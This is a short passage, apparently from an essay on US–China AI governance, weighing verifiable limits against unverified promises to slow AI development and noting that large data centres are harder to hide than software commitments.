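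That is a strong argument against an unverified promise to slow down, but a weaker one against limits that both sides can check. Openness also has some advantages for the United States, since a rival that can see what American laboratories are doing has less reason to assume the worst. American laboratories aren't fully open either, because they can keep their strongest models for internal use. Beijing has reason for doubt too, because the next American president could abandon whatever this one signs. Both worries are most serious for promises about software and least serious for very large data centres, which neither government could easily hide.
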